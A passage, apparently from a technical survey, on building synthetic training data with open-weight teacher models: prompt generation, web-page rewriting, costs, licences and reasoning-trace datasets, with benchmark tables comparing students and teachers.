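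Miranda and colleagues tested their advice on Tagalog, which they had not used in the scoring. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples from each source and tested it on FilBench, a set of Filipino language tasks. It scored 47.2 with public data, 47.7 with data from GPT-4o mini and 49.5 with data from Gemma 3 27B. One of the researchers, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each teacher on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.1 for fluency and GPT-4o mini 2.8. Replacing the closed model improved the student here, though GPT-4o mini was a cheap model, not OpenAI's best.

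The best way to produce prompts also varied by language. In German, inventing new prompts worked best for all three teacher models tested. In Arabic and Indonesian, it was usually better to answer existing prompts or translate English ones. Prompts translated by a small dedicated translation model led to clearly worse results than those translated by a language model.

### Letting the model invent the prompts

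The prompts in Xu's main experiment came from Magpie, a method that several of the same researchers published in 2024. The text a chat model receives contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and then a marker that opens the model's turn. With Magpie, the developer supplies only the first marker. The most likely continuation is a message that a user might send, so the model writes one. The developer then gives that message to the model as an ordinary prompt and records the answer.

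Repeating this with random sampling produces millions of different prompts without any seed examples. The developer must control the exact text that enters the model, which is easy with an open-weight model. A closed chat service normally adds the markers itself.

Magpie showed that an open-weight model could generate a whole chat dataset by itself, including the prompts. But those prompts are the model's predictions of what people would ask. Ma and colleagues generally got better student models from prompts that people had written, so Magpie is most useful to a developer who has no users to collect prompts from.

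### Rewriting web pages for pretraining

Rewriting a page is easier for a generator than answering questions, because the page supplies the facts. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, tests how large the rewriting model needs to be. Llama models of three sizes each rewrote 10 billion tokens of text, and the researchers trained a new model on each rewritten set together with 10 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy was 45.5% with web data alone, 47.3% with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with the 3-billion one and 49.2% with the 8-billion one.

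The rewriter's model family made just as little difference. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave accuracies between 48.9% and 49.9%. The best result came from OLMo 2 7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores of the four.

Niklaus and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes. They had Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematical word problems, mixed the problems with an equal amount of web text, and trained students of four sizes on 21 billion tokens. The table shows each student's average score on 12 tests.

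| Rewriter's parameters | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Every student model improved when the rewriter grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Above 1 billion, the scores rose and fell without a trend. Repeated runs differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the 12-billion-parameter rewriter's small lead with the largest student could be due to chance.

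One billion parameters aren't always enough, however. *BeyondWeb* found a further gain of 1.5 points between 1 and 3 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama was too weak to write useful versions. Niklaus and colleagues themselves found that a 4-billion-parameter model did better with a complicated prompt that asked it to plan before rewriting. A developer should therefore test two or three small models with the actual prompt, but none of these results shows that the job needs a frontier model.

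### FinePhrase, an open recipe

Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset. They had SmolLM2 rewrite pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as mathematical problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. SmolLM2 is a 1.7-billion-parameter open-weight model from Hugging Face, where most of the researchers work. A model trained on an equal mixture of the tables and good web text scored 17.18, compared with 13.77 for the best web dataset they tested.

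Averaged over the four formats, SmolLM2's data gave a higher score than data from a Qwen3 model of the same size (16.55 versus 14.49), even though Qwen3 followed the instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 math problems, all of Qwen3's outputs had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

The researchers think Qwen's data was too uniform. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2's openings were far more varied. Its training had also included rewriting tasks, which may be the simpler explanation. Either way, a developer who checked only whether the generators followed instructions would have chosen the worse one.

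Rewritten text can't completely replace ordinary web text. Students trained only on rewritten tables scored 13.74, about the same as with the best web data. Adding ordinary web text raised the score to 14.83. The ordinary text mainly restored common-sense knowledge and familiarity with everyday language. In further tests, mixtures with 60% to 80% rewritten text worked best.

Good source pages help as well, although studies disagree about how much. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on Portuguese text. Rewriting good pages added 3.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter student, while rewriting poor ones added only 0.5. In *BeyondWeb*, rewritten poor pages did nearly as well as rewritten good ones (48.6% against 49.2%), but both mixtures also contained good web text. Niklaus and colleagues also found that source quality mattered much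 less once the mixture included good web text.

### What the text costs

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 answers averaging 800 tokens, or 80 million output tokens in total. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, a closed model would cost $1,600. An open-weight model on a rented service, at an illustrative $4.18 per million, would cost about $334. These figures exclude the cost of processing the prompts and assume that the models answer directly. If the closed model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer and the provider charged for them, the cost would rise to $5,600.

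At this scale, the $1,266 saving hardly justifies a worse student model, since it would pay for a few days of an engineer's time at most. Trials are also cheap, as five open-weight candidates could each answer 10,000 prompts for about $167 in total.

For pretraining, by contrast, a dataset the size of FinePhrase would cost $9.7 million at $20 per million tokens, and $2 million even at $4.18. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase in about 14,700 GPU hours, which would cost less than $30,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A 70-billion-parameter Llama took around 352,000 GPU hours to write REWIRE, an earlier dataset with fewer tokens. For bulk rewriting, a small open-weight model is the sensible first choice even when a frontier model is available.

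### Many cheap attempts or a few good ones

A developer can also spend the savings on more attempts. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compares a strong and a weak model at the same total computation, a method known as compute-matched sampling. Generating a token takes computation roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so for answers of equal length:

weak model's attempts = strong model's attempts × (strong model's parameters / weak model's parameters)

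A 9-billion-parameter model can therefore make three attempts for each one by a 27-billion-parameter model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model solves half of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt, and that the small model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, the small model has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts. It would supply correct solutions to more of the problems than the large model, and often several different solutions to the same problem. If its chance per attempt were 10%, it would solve about 27% of the problems, and the large model would be the better choice.

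Real problems also vary in difficulty, and extra attempts don't help with those the small model can never solve. Even so, the study found that the weaker model's data could cover more problems and contain more varied solutions, and students trained on it could consistently beat those trained on the stronger model's data. The weaker model also more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer doesn't catch.

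For a developer who pays by the token, price is a better basis for comparison than parameter count. At the prices above, one closed answer costs as much as 4.8 open-weight ones. But extra attempts help most when a verifier can tell which are correct. A letter of complaint can only be scored by a reward model, and picking the best of five answers barely helped Xu's student models.

### Licences that allow training on outputs

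Even if a developer can download a model, its licence may restrict what they can do with the text it generates. The table covers the licences of several teachers mentioned so far.

| Licence | Teachers | Training other models on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Granite 4.0, SmolLM2 | Allowed, with no special conditions |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Allowed, with no special conditions |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 models | Allowed, but a model distributed to others must have a name beginning with "Llama" |
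| Gemma | Gemma 3 models | Allowed, but Google's restrictions on use carry over to a model trained to imitate Gemma |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Aya Expanse, Command A | Non-commercial use only |

Licences change between versions, so a developer has to check the exact model. Meta's licences before Llama 3.1, for example, prohibited using outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family. Apache 2.0 and MIT are the safest choices for a dataset that other people will reuse, because the other licences can impose conditions on every model trained on the data. Licensing can also affect quality, since a company that sells its models could not use Aya Expanse or Command A, two of the four highest-scoring teachers in *Polyglot Teachers*.

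## Reasoning traces from open-weight models

Open-weight models can also write long reasoning traces, which programs can't produce and which people have so far written badly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, giving developers a strong source of traces that they may freely train on. Within months, student models trained only on traces from open-weight teachers scored about as well on one mathematics exam as OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini. Choosing a teacher is still difficult, and two studies that used closely related prompts seem to rank the teachers in opposite orders.

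### What changed in January 2025

OpenAI's o1 started the trend for reasoning models in late 2024 but hid its reasoning steps, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. A few other models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, showed theirs but were weaker. R1 showed its traces and matched o1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 79.8% for R1, 79.2% for o1 and 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview.

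DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January under the MIT licence. Its paid service returned R1's reasoning traces as well as its answers, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, which reproduces the press release. DeepSeek also let customers train other models on the service's outputs, which cost $2.19 per million tokens at launch. The service mattered because R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's instructions for running it assume 16 data-centre GPUs.

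DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by training open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, using supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
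| R1's student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1's student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1's student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1's student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1's student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1's student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
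| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The smallest student beat both closed models in mathematics, but neither of those models writes long traces before answering. On GPQA's science questions, the same student scored about half as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models seem to learn how to search for an answer from traces much more easily than they learn scientific knowledge.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model needs a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for the same base model trained on R1's traces. The gap was also wide on LiveCodeBench (40.2 against 57.2) but narrower on GPQA (55.0 against 62.1) and MATH 500 (91.6 against 94.3). Liu and colleagues measured the base model at 4.5 on AIME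 2024. By that figure, reinforcement learning alone produced 62% of the gain that came from training on R1's traces.

Smaller models may need the traces even more. DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better, scoring 22.3 on AIME 2024, but a model of the same size trained on R1's traces scored 55.5.

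Some of R1's ability may come from closed models. DeepSeek says that it pretrained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Swapping a closed teacher for an open one

Almost immediately, researchers directly replaced a closed teacher with R1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and generated answers with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed model that showed its reasoning traces. They removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then sampled from the rest across 50 fields, favouring questions for which Gemini had written long traces. The result was s1K, the set of 1,000 examples that Shrestha and colleagues compared with logic puzzles.

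A week after publishing s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues released a second version with R1's answers to the same 1,000 questions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version with the same procedure. Training on the first version took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which would cost less than $15 at an assumed $2 per GPU hour.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
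| None | 26.7 | not reported | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 Gemini traces | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 1,000 R1 traces | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

The student scored higher on all four tests when trained on R1's traces, so in this case replacing the closed teacher did not lower its scores. Most of the differences are small. The student attempted each AIME problem only once, so R1's lead is two problems out of 30 in 2024 and seven in 2025. On GPQA it is eight questions out of 198.

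R1's student may lead on AIME 2025 partly because it reasoned for longer. The researchers made a student continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Doing this up to four times raised Gemini's student from 26.7 to 36.7. Doing it up to twice left R1's student at 50.0, so that student had apparently learned to reason for long enough without prompting.

The comparison is unusually well matched, and any bias in the choice of questions should have favoured Gemini. But R1 was also the stronger model, as Gemini scored only 60.0 on AIME 2024. The swap shows that a good open teacher can replace a weaker closed one, whereas a developer who has lost access to the best model available needs to replace a stronger one. Muennighoff and colleagues also report, without figures, that the student did worse with traces from Claude 3.7, another closed model, than with R1's.

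### The spread of open trace datasets

After R1's release, trace datasets grew from a thousand examples to more than a million within months. The OpenThoughts project released several in succession. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports how 7-billion-parameter students trained on them scored on AIME 2024. A student trained on a forerunner with 17,000 examples scored 14.3. Students trained on the next three datasets, with 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, scored 29.3, 60.7 and 69.0.

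Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, took 1.89 million prompts from existing collections, had three open-weight models answer them, and released two of the resulting datasets. The researchers work for the Chinese property company Beike, which built one of the three models, AM-Thinking-v1. Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleDiff*, took the mathematics from one of Beike's datasets and added more than a million new problems.

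The table lists some of the datasets from 2025. Its last column shows whether the developers removed examples with wrong answers.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's weights | Examples | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Closed | 1,000 | Mostly not |
| s1K-1.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Open, MIT licence | 1,000 | No |
| OpenThoughts-114K | DeepSeek R1 | Open, MIT licence | 114,000 | Yes, in mathematics and code |
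| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | QwQ-32B | Open | 1.2 million | No |
| AM-Qwen3-Distilled | Qwen3-235B | Open | 1.89 million | Yes |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | AM-Thinking-v1 | Open | 1.89 million | Yes |
| ScaleDiff-Math | Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B | Open | 1.7 million | Only in the part by Qwen3-235B |

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good trace dataset. In most of them, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one step in how the dataset was made. The source of the questions made a large difference. With R1 answering every question, the best source of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8 on eight tests, and the worst gave 21.6. Mixing question sources helped less than they expected. For programming, a mix of the two best sources gave 41.3, while a mix of the best sixteen gave 36.4.

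*OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* asked its teacher model each question 16 times and kept all the answers. In its trials this worked about as well as using more questions, so about 75,000 questions were enough for 1.2 million examples.

Closed models still did some of the work on these datasets. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of OpenThoughts' programming questions, GPT-4.1-mini helped select its mathematics and science questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the s1K questions by field. None of these tasks seems to need a closed model. Pei and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model to select hard problems, and it worked well.

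### QwQ or R1 as the teacher

Guha and colleagues compared R1, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the final version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B as teachers. They made separate datasets of programming and mathematics questions. The table shows the student's average scores on three programming tests, three mathematics tests, two science tests, and all eight tests together.

| Questions | Teacher | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests | All tests |
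|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| Programming | R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Programming | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics | R1 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

Guha and colleagues report that QwQ beat R1 by 1.9 points "for code" and 2.6 "for math", but these are differences in the average score across all eight tests. When the student was tested on the subject it had trained on, QwQ led by 2.3 points in programming and 6.8 in mathematics. R1 led in two of the other combinations of training and test subject, most clearly on programming tests after training on mathematics.

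This is another case in which the better problem-solver was the worse teacher. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a collection of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers had also chosen their questions and filters in experiments with R1 as the teacher, which should have given R1 an advantage. Phi's results show that a bad choice of teacher can still produce a very weak student. A programming score of 0.5 after training on programming questions suggests that something was wrong with both the form and the quality of the student's answers.

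Two months later, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou reached the opposite conclusion in *Klear-Reasoner*. They had three teacher models answer prompts from OpenThoughts3-1.2M and trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the results. One of the teachers was R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in May 2025.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
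| QwQ-32B | 62.71 | 53.13 | 44.44 |
| R1 (January 2025) | 67.71 | 50.00 | 50.90 |
| R1-0528 | 73.54 | 64.58 | 53.05 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the strongest teacher produces the best student and that QwQ is the weakest of the three. The first conclusion follows from the table and doesn't contradict Guha and colleagues, who didn't test R1-0528. The second is less certain, because QwQ's student beat the original R1's student on AIME 2025. Averaged over the two AIME exams, QwQ's student scored 57.9 and R1's scored 58.9, a difference of less than one problem per exam.

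What remains is a disagreement about programming, where R1 led by 6.5 points in one study and trailed by 2.3 in the other, and a smaller one about the size of QwQ's lead in mathematics. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The mixture of questions.** Guha and colleagues trained on one subject at a time. About 71% of OpenThoughts3-1.2M is mathematics. If Su's prompts had similar proportions, their student resembles the one that Guha and colleagues trained on mathematics, and in that case too R1 was the better teacher for programming tests.
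- **The student.** Su and colleagues used a newer base model, while Guha and colleagues used an older chat model. The newer one may have been better able to learn from R1. Family resemblance can't explain the reversal, since both students and QwQ are Qwen models.
- **The length limit.** Su and colleagues trained on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. A lower limit would cut off the ends of long traces and put the wordier teacher at a disadvantage.
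- **The tests.** Su and colleagues used only three. Guha and colleagues averaged eight, including easier mathematics tests than AIME.

The length limit can have a large effect. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on s1K with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the limit cut off 74% of the examples, often before the answer. The student scored 30.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0 when trained on the full examples. It also wrote three times as much per problem, probably because it had seen too few examples of how to finish. Developers comparing teachers should therefore check how many of each teacher's traces the limit cuts off.

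Filtering is a less likely explanation because Guha and colleagues didn't remove wrong answers before comparing teachers, and Su and colleagues kept wrong answers in their main dataset.

QwQ and the original R1 are close as teachers of mathematics, so the practical difference for a developer is mostly hardware. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as QwQ. But holding the whole model takes about twenty times as much memory, which makes QwQ easier to run.

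### Three teachers with only correct answers

In the comparisons of QwQ and R1, one teacher may have done better only because it made fewer mistakes. Tian and colleagues largely ruled this out by having each of their three teachers retry each prompt until its response passed an automatic check. They kept 1.89 million prompts for which all three teachers had an acceptable response. The checks included unit tests for programs, comparison with reference answers for mathematics, and a reward model for chat. They then trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model separately on each teacher's set of responses.

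| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | LiveCodeBench | Average tokens per example | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 | 3,757 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 | 4,197 | 3.0 |
| R1 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 | 3,785 | 2.9 |

The best and worst students differ by 13.4 points on AIME 2024 and 19.4 on AIME 2025. These gaps are much larger than the one between QwQ and R1, and they are based on 64 attempts at each problem. Correct answers from different teachers evidently aren't interchangeable, as Hu and colleagues also found with much smaller students.

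The best-performing teacher is the researchers' own model, and they reused the training settings and test instructions from their earlier work with it, which may have helped its student. They also filtered the three datasets with different perplexity thresholds, so the data isn't perfectly matched. An independent replication would be worthwhile, and it is possible because the two newer datasets are public.

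Tian and colleagues point to the low perplexity of AM-Thinking-v1's text, which agrees with Ren's finding that students learn better from text they can predict. But perplexity doesn't explain how the other two teachers ranked. R1's text was slightly more predictable than Qwen3's, yet R1's student did worse on three of the four tests.

Another possible explanation is that AM-Thinking-v1 varies the length of its traces more. Its mathematics data contains many examples with fewer than 1,024 tokens and many with more than 10,240. Tian and colleagues think that this taught the student to write briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. The student wrote an average of 3,496 tokens on MATH 500 and 15,274 on AIME 2024. However, R1's student also adjusted its length, from 3,613 tokens to 11,854, so this adjustment alone can't explain the gap. On LiveCodeBench, R1's student wrote the most,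 almost 31,000 tokens per problem, but scored lowest.

More data from the same teacher seems to have helped little. Tian's student model, trained on 1.89 million examples from R1, scored 70.9 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 after training on 800,000. The prompts and test conditions differed, but the extra data made much less difference than changing the teacher did.

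At DeepSeek's launch price, generating 1.89 million R1 responses of this average length would have cost about $15,700, not counting the attempts that failed the checks.

### Hard problems and a small teacher

Traces are most useful on problems that are difficult for the student model. Pei and colleagues tested this with 558,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-235B had solved. To find the hard ones, they used AdaptThink, a small model that either reasons at length or answers at once, depending on the problem. Its first token shows which it will do, so sorting a problem takes almost no computation. It selected lengthy reasoning for 192,000 of the problems.

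The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on different selections and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests. The untrained student scored 22.8.

| Training problems | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, reduced to the same number as the hard ones | 192,000 | 45.1 |
| Random | 192,000 | 53.3 |
| Hard | 192,000 | 56.6 |
| All easy problems | 366,000 | 48.9 |
| All problems | 558,000 | 59.2 |
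| All problems and new hard ones | 1.7 million | 65.9 |

The hard third of the dataset produced 93% of the gain from the full dataset, so a developer short of computing time could leave out most of the easy problems and lose little.

A model with 8 billion parameters generated the new problems in the last row. Pei and colleagues trained it only to generate problems, using the 192,000 hard ones as examples, and then used the Magpie method to produce new ones from it. AdaptThink classified about 88% of these as hard. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, generated the traces.

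Adding this material raised the average from 59.2 to 65.9. Qwen3-8B scored 68.9, so the student finished only three points behind a teacher that can run on modest hardware. The result shows that a small teacher's traces can still add a good deal to a large dataset from a much bigger teacher. It isn't a matched comparison of Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-235B, because the number of problems also changed.

An 8-billion-parameter teacher is about a thirtieth the size of Qwen3-235B but needs roughly a third of the computation, because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

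### Traces that reach the wrong answer

None of the new problems in ScaleDiff-Math came with a known answer, so Pei and colleagues couldn't check the solutions. They removed solutions that were repetitive or had no clear final answer. They also removed problems on which the untrained student already agreed with the teacher, because the student had little left to learn from them. Two models are more likely to be right when they agree, so this second filter removes many of the most reliable answers. It also keeps the teacher's mistakes wherever the student didn't make the same ones, but the student still improved.

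Wrong answers did surprisingly little harm in other datasets too. Claude graded only 53.6% of Gemini's answers in s1K as correct, yet training on them almost doubled the student's score on AIME 2024. R1 answered 63.0% of the same questions correctly. In the OpenThoughts experiments, using a GPT model to remove wrong mathematics answers gave an average score of 40.0, while removing the same number of answers at random gave 41.6.

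Su and colleagues found that the effect of including incorrect traces depends on the difficulty of the problems. They trained a student model on either correct traces only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, separately for easy and hard mathematics problems. With easy problems, the student scored 45.0 on AIME 2024 after training on correct traces only and 40.2 after training on the mixture. With hard problems, the mixture was slightly better, at 47.3 against 45.6. On AIME 2025, the choice of traces changed the scores by less than a point at either difficulty.

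The paper's explanation is that wrong traces give the student a contrast with right ones. This is doubtful, because SFT trains the student to imitate every trace and nothing in the data marks the wrong ones. It seems more likely that a failed attempt at a hard problem still contains many sound steps, such as trying a simple case or checking a result, while a wrong answer to an easy problem usually comes from a plain mistake. The advantage on hard problems is only 1.7 points, or half a problem, so the safer conclusion is that wrong traces on hard problems do no clear harm.

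A developer without a verifier can still build a useful trace dataset, which allows a much wider choice of problems. For easy problems, checking the answers is worthwhile and usually takes little effort.

### How far open traces have taken students

The next table compares students that learned to reason only by SFT on traces from open-weight models. The NVIDIA model's figures and training description come from *Klear-Reasoner*.

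| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | R1 | 800,000 | 51.3 | 38.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B before RL | R1-0528 | 1.5 million | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | An R1-0528 model | 5 million | 84.7 | 78.2 |
| Tian's 32B student | AM-Thinking-v1 | 1.89 million | 84.3 | 72.2 |

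Muennighoff and colleagues list OpenAI's o3-mini at 83.8 and 80.9 in its strongest setting. The best student models trained on open traces reached the same level on the 2024 exam but fell short of it on the 2025 exam. The 2025 score is the better guide because the older problems are more likely to have appeared in training data.

Alibaba trained its own Qwen3-8B partly on a larger model's token probabilities, which contain more information than text does. It scored 76.0 and 67.3 on the same tests. Su and colleagues matched it by starting from the same base model and training only on traces that anyone can generate. Reinforcement learning then raised their student model's scores to 83.2 and 75.6.

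The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a student's score depends partly on how many tokens it may use per answer. The limit was 64,000 for the NVIDIA model and 32,000 for the Klear model. When Su and colleagues doubled the limit for their finished model, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 75.6 to 83.2.

Scores for the same model also vary between papers. DeepSeek reports 49.1 on GPQA for its 7-billion-parameter student, while Guha and colleagues measured 33.2. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7, so it leads by either 4.6 or 20.5 points, depending on which figure is right. Scores can even vary within a paper. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6 on AIME 2024 in one table and at 58.3 in another. Claims that a student has overtaken another lab's model are reliable only if the same people tested both in the same way.

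Almost all of this evidence concerns mathematics, programming and science questions with short answers. About 42% of the prompts in Tian's datasets were general chat, but the researchers reported no chat tests, so their results don't show whether open-weight traces are as good for legal arguments or medical explanations as for exam problems.

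## Data generated by the model being trained

Some developers can do without a teacher because the student can generate its own training data. This requires only computing time, not another company's permission. A model can learn little from text it would have written anyway, so the methods that succeed add information from outside, usually a check that separates good outputs from bad ones.

### Self-Instruct

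In an early and influential version, the outside information was little more than 175 example tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote the tasks with their labmates. They then had the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, produce the rest of the dataset in a loop:

1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two from earlier rounds, and have it continue the list.
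2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first, because otherwise most inputs end up with the same label.
4. Discard near-duplicates and add the remaining instructions to the pool.

The last step uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. The usual score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about winter" share a sequence of five words and have 13 words in total, so they score 10/13, or 0.77. The filter only accepts scores below 0.7, so it would reject the second instruction. It would keep "Suggest a title for a poem about the sea", which scores 10/16, or 0.63, against the first.

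The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. In a sample of 200, only 58% of the answers were correct. Even so, fine-tuning on the examples raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of the first InstructGPT, which was trained on human demonstrations. On 252 practical requests, such as writing emails, the fine-tuned model's share of acceptable answers was 5 percentage points below the first InstructGPT's. Later InstructGPT models did better than both.

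The very low starting score explains much of the gain. GPT-3 usually answered instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. A model can learn what an answer looks like even from a wrong one. The gains on the practical requests nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions.

Later methods got more from the same starting material. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a LLaMA model write instructions for existing web pages and used the pages' human-written text as the answers. *Rethinking Data Synthesis* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 15,000 examples to write new prompts and answers. Adding about 16,000 of these to the original examples raised another small model's average score from 45.8 to 47.2. The added examples helped only when the generator had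 trained on the prompts as well as the answers.

### What a stronger teacher bought

Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on the new answers than when trained on its own answers. The prompts and the student stayed the same, so the difference is a fair measure of how much the better teacher helped.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) kept the 175 seed tasks and a simpler version of the loop, but used text-davinci-003 to generate all the examples. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Using them to train LLaMA 7B, which has one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters, cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Such ratings can miss a large loss of ability, as the ChatGPT imitations showed.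 Still, Wang and colleagues suspected that their own method works best with large models, so a model as small as Alpaca may have needed the outside teacher. Using text-davinci-003 also meant accepting OpenAI's terms, which were one reason Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use.

*Evolution without Large Models* repeats the Alpaca method with several teacher models and 20,000 examples from each. The table gives the average scores of two small student models on six tests, which cover subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

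| Writer of the examples | Gemma 2B | Qwen 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.9 | 40.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Zephyr-7B (open-weight) | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (open-weight) | 38.3 | 38.3 |

GPT-4's data raised the Gemma student's average by 3.2 points and the Qwen student's by 1.0. The other three datasets all lowered the Qwen student's average. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) also tests a compromise, in which GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do the tasks and Zephyr-7B follows it when writing the examples. With this data, the Gemma student averaged 38.9, almost as high as with GPT-4's data, and the Qwen student averaged 40.1, just below its score before fine-tuning.

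### Training on verified attempts

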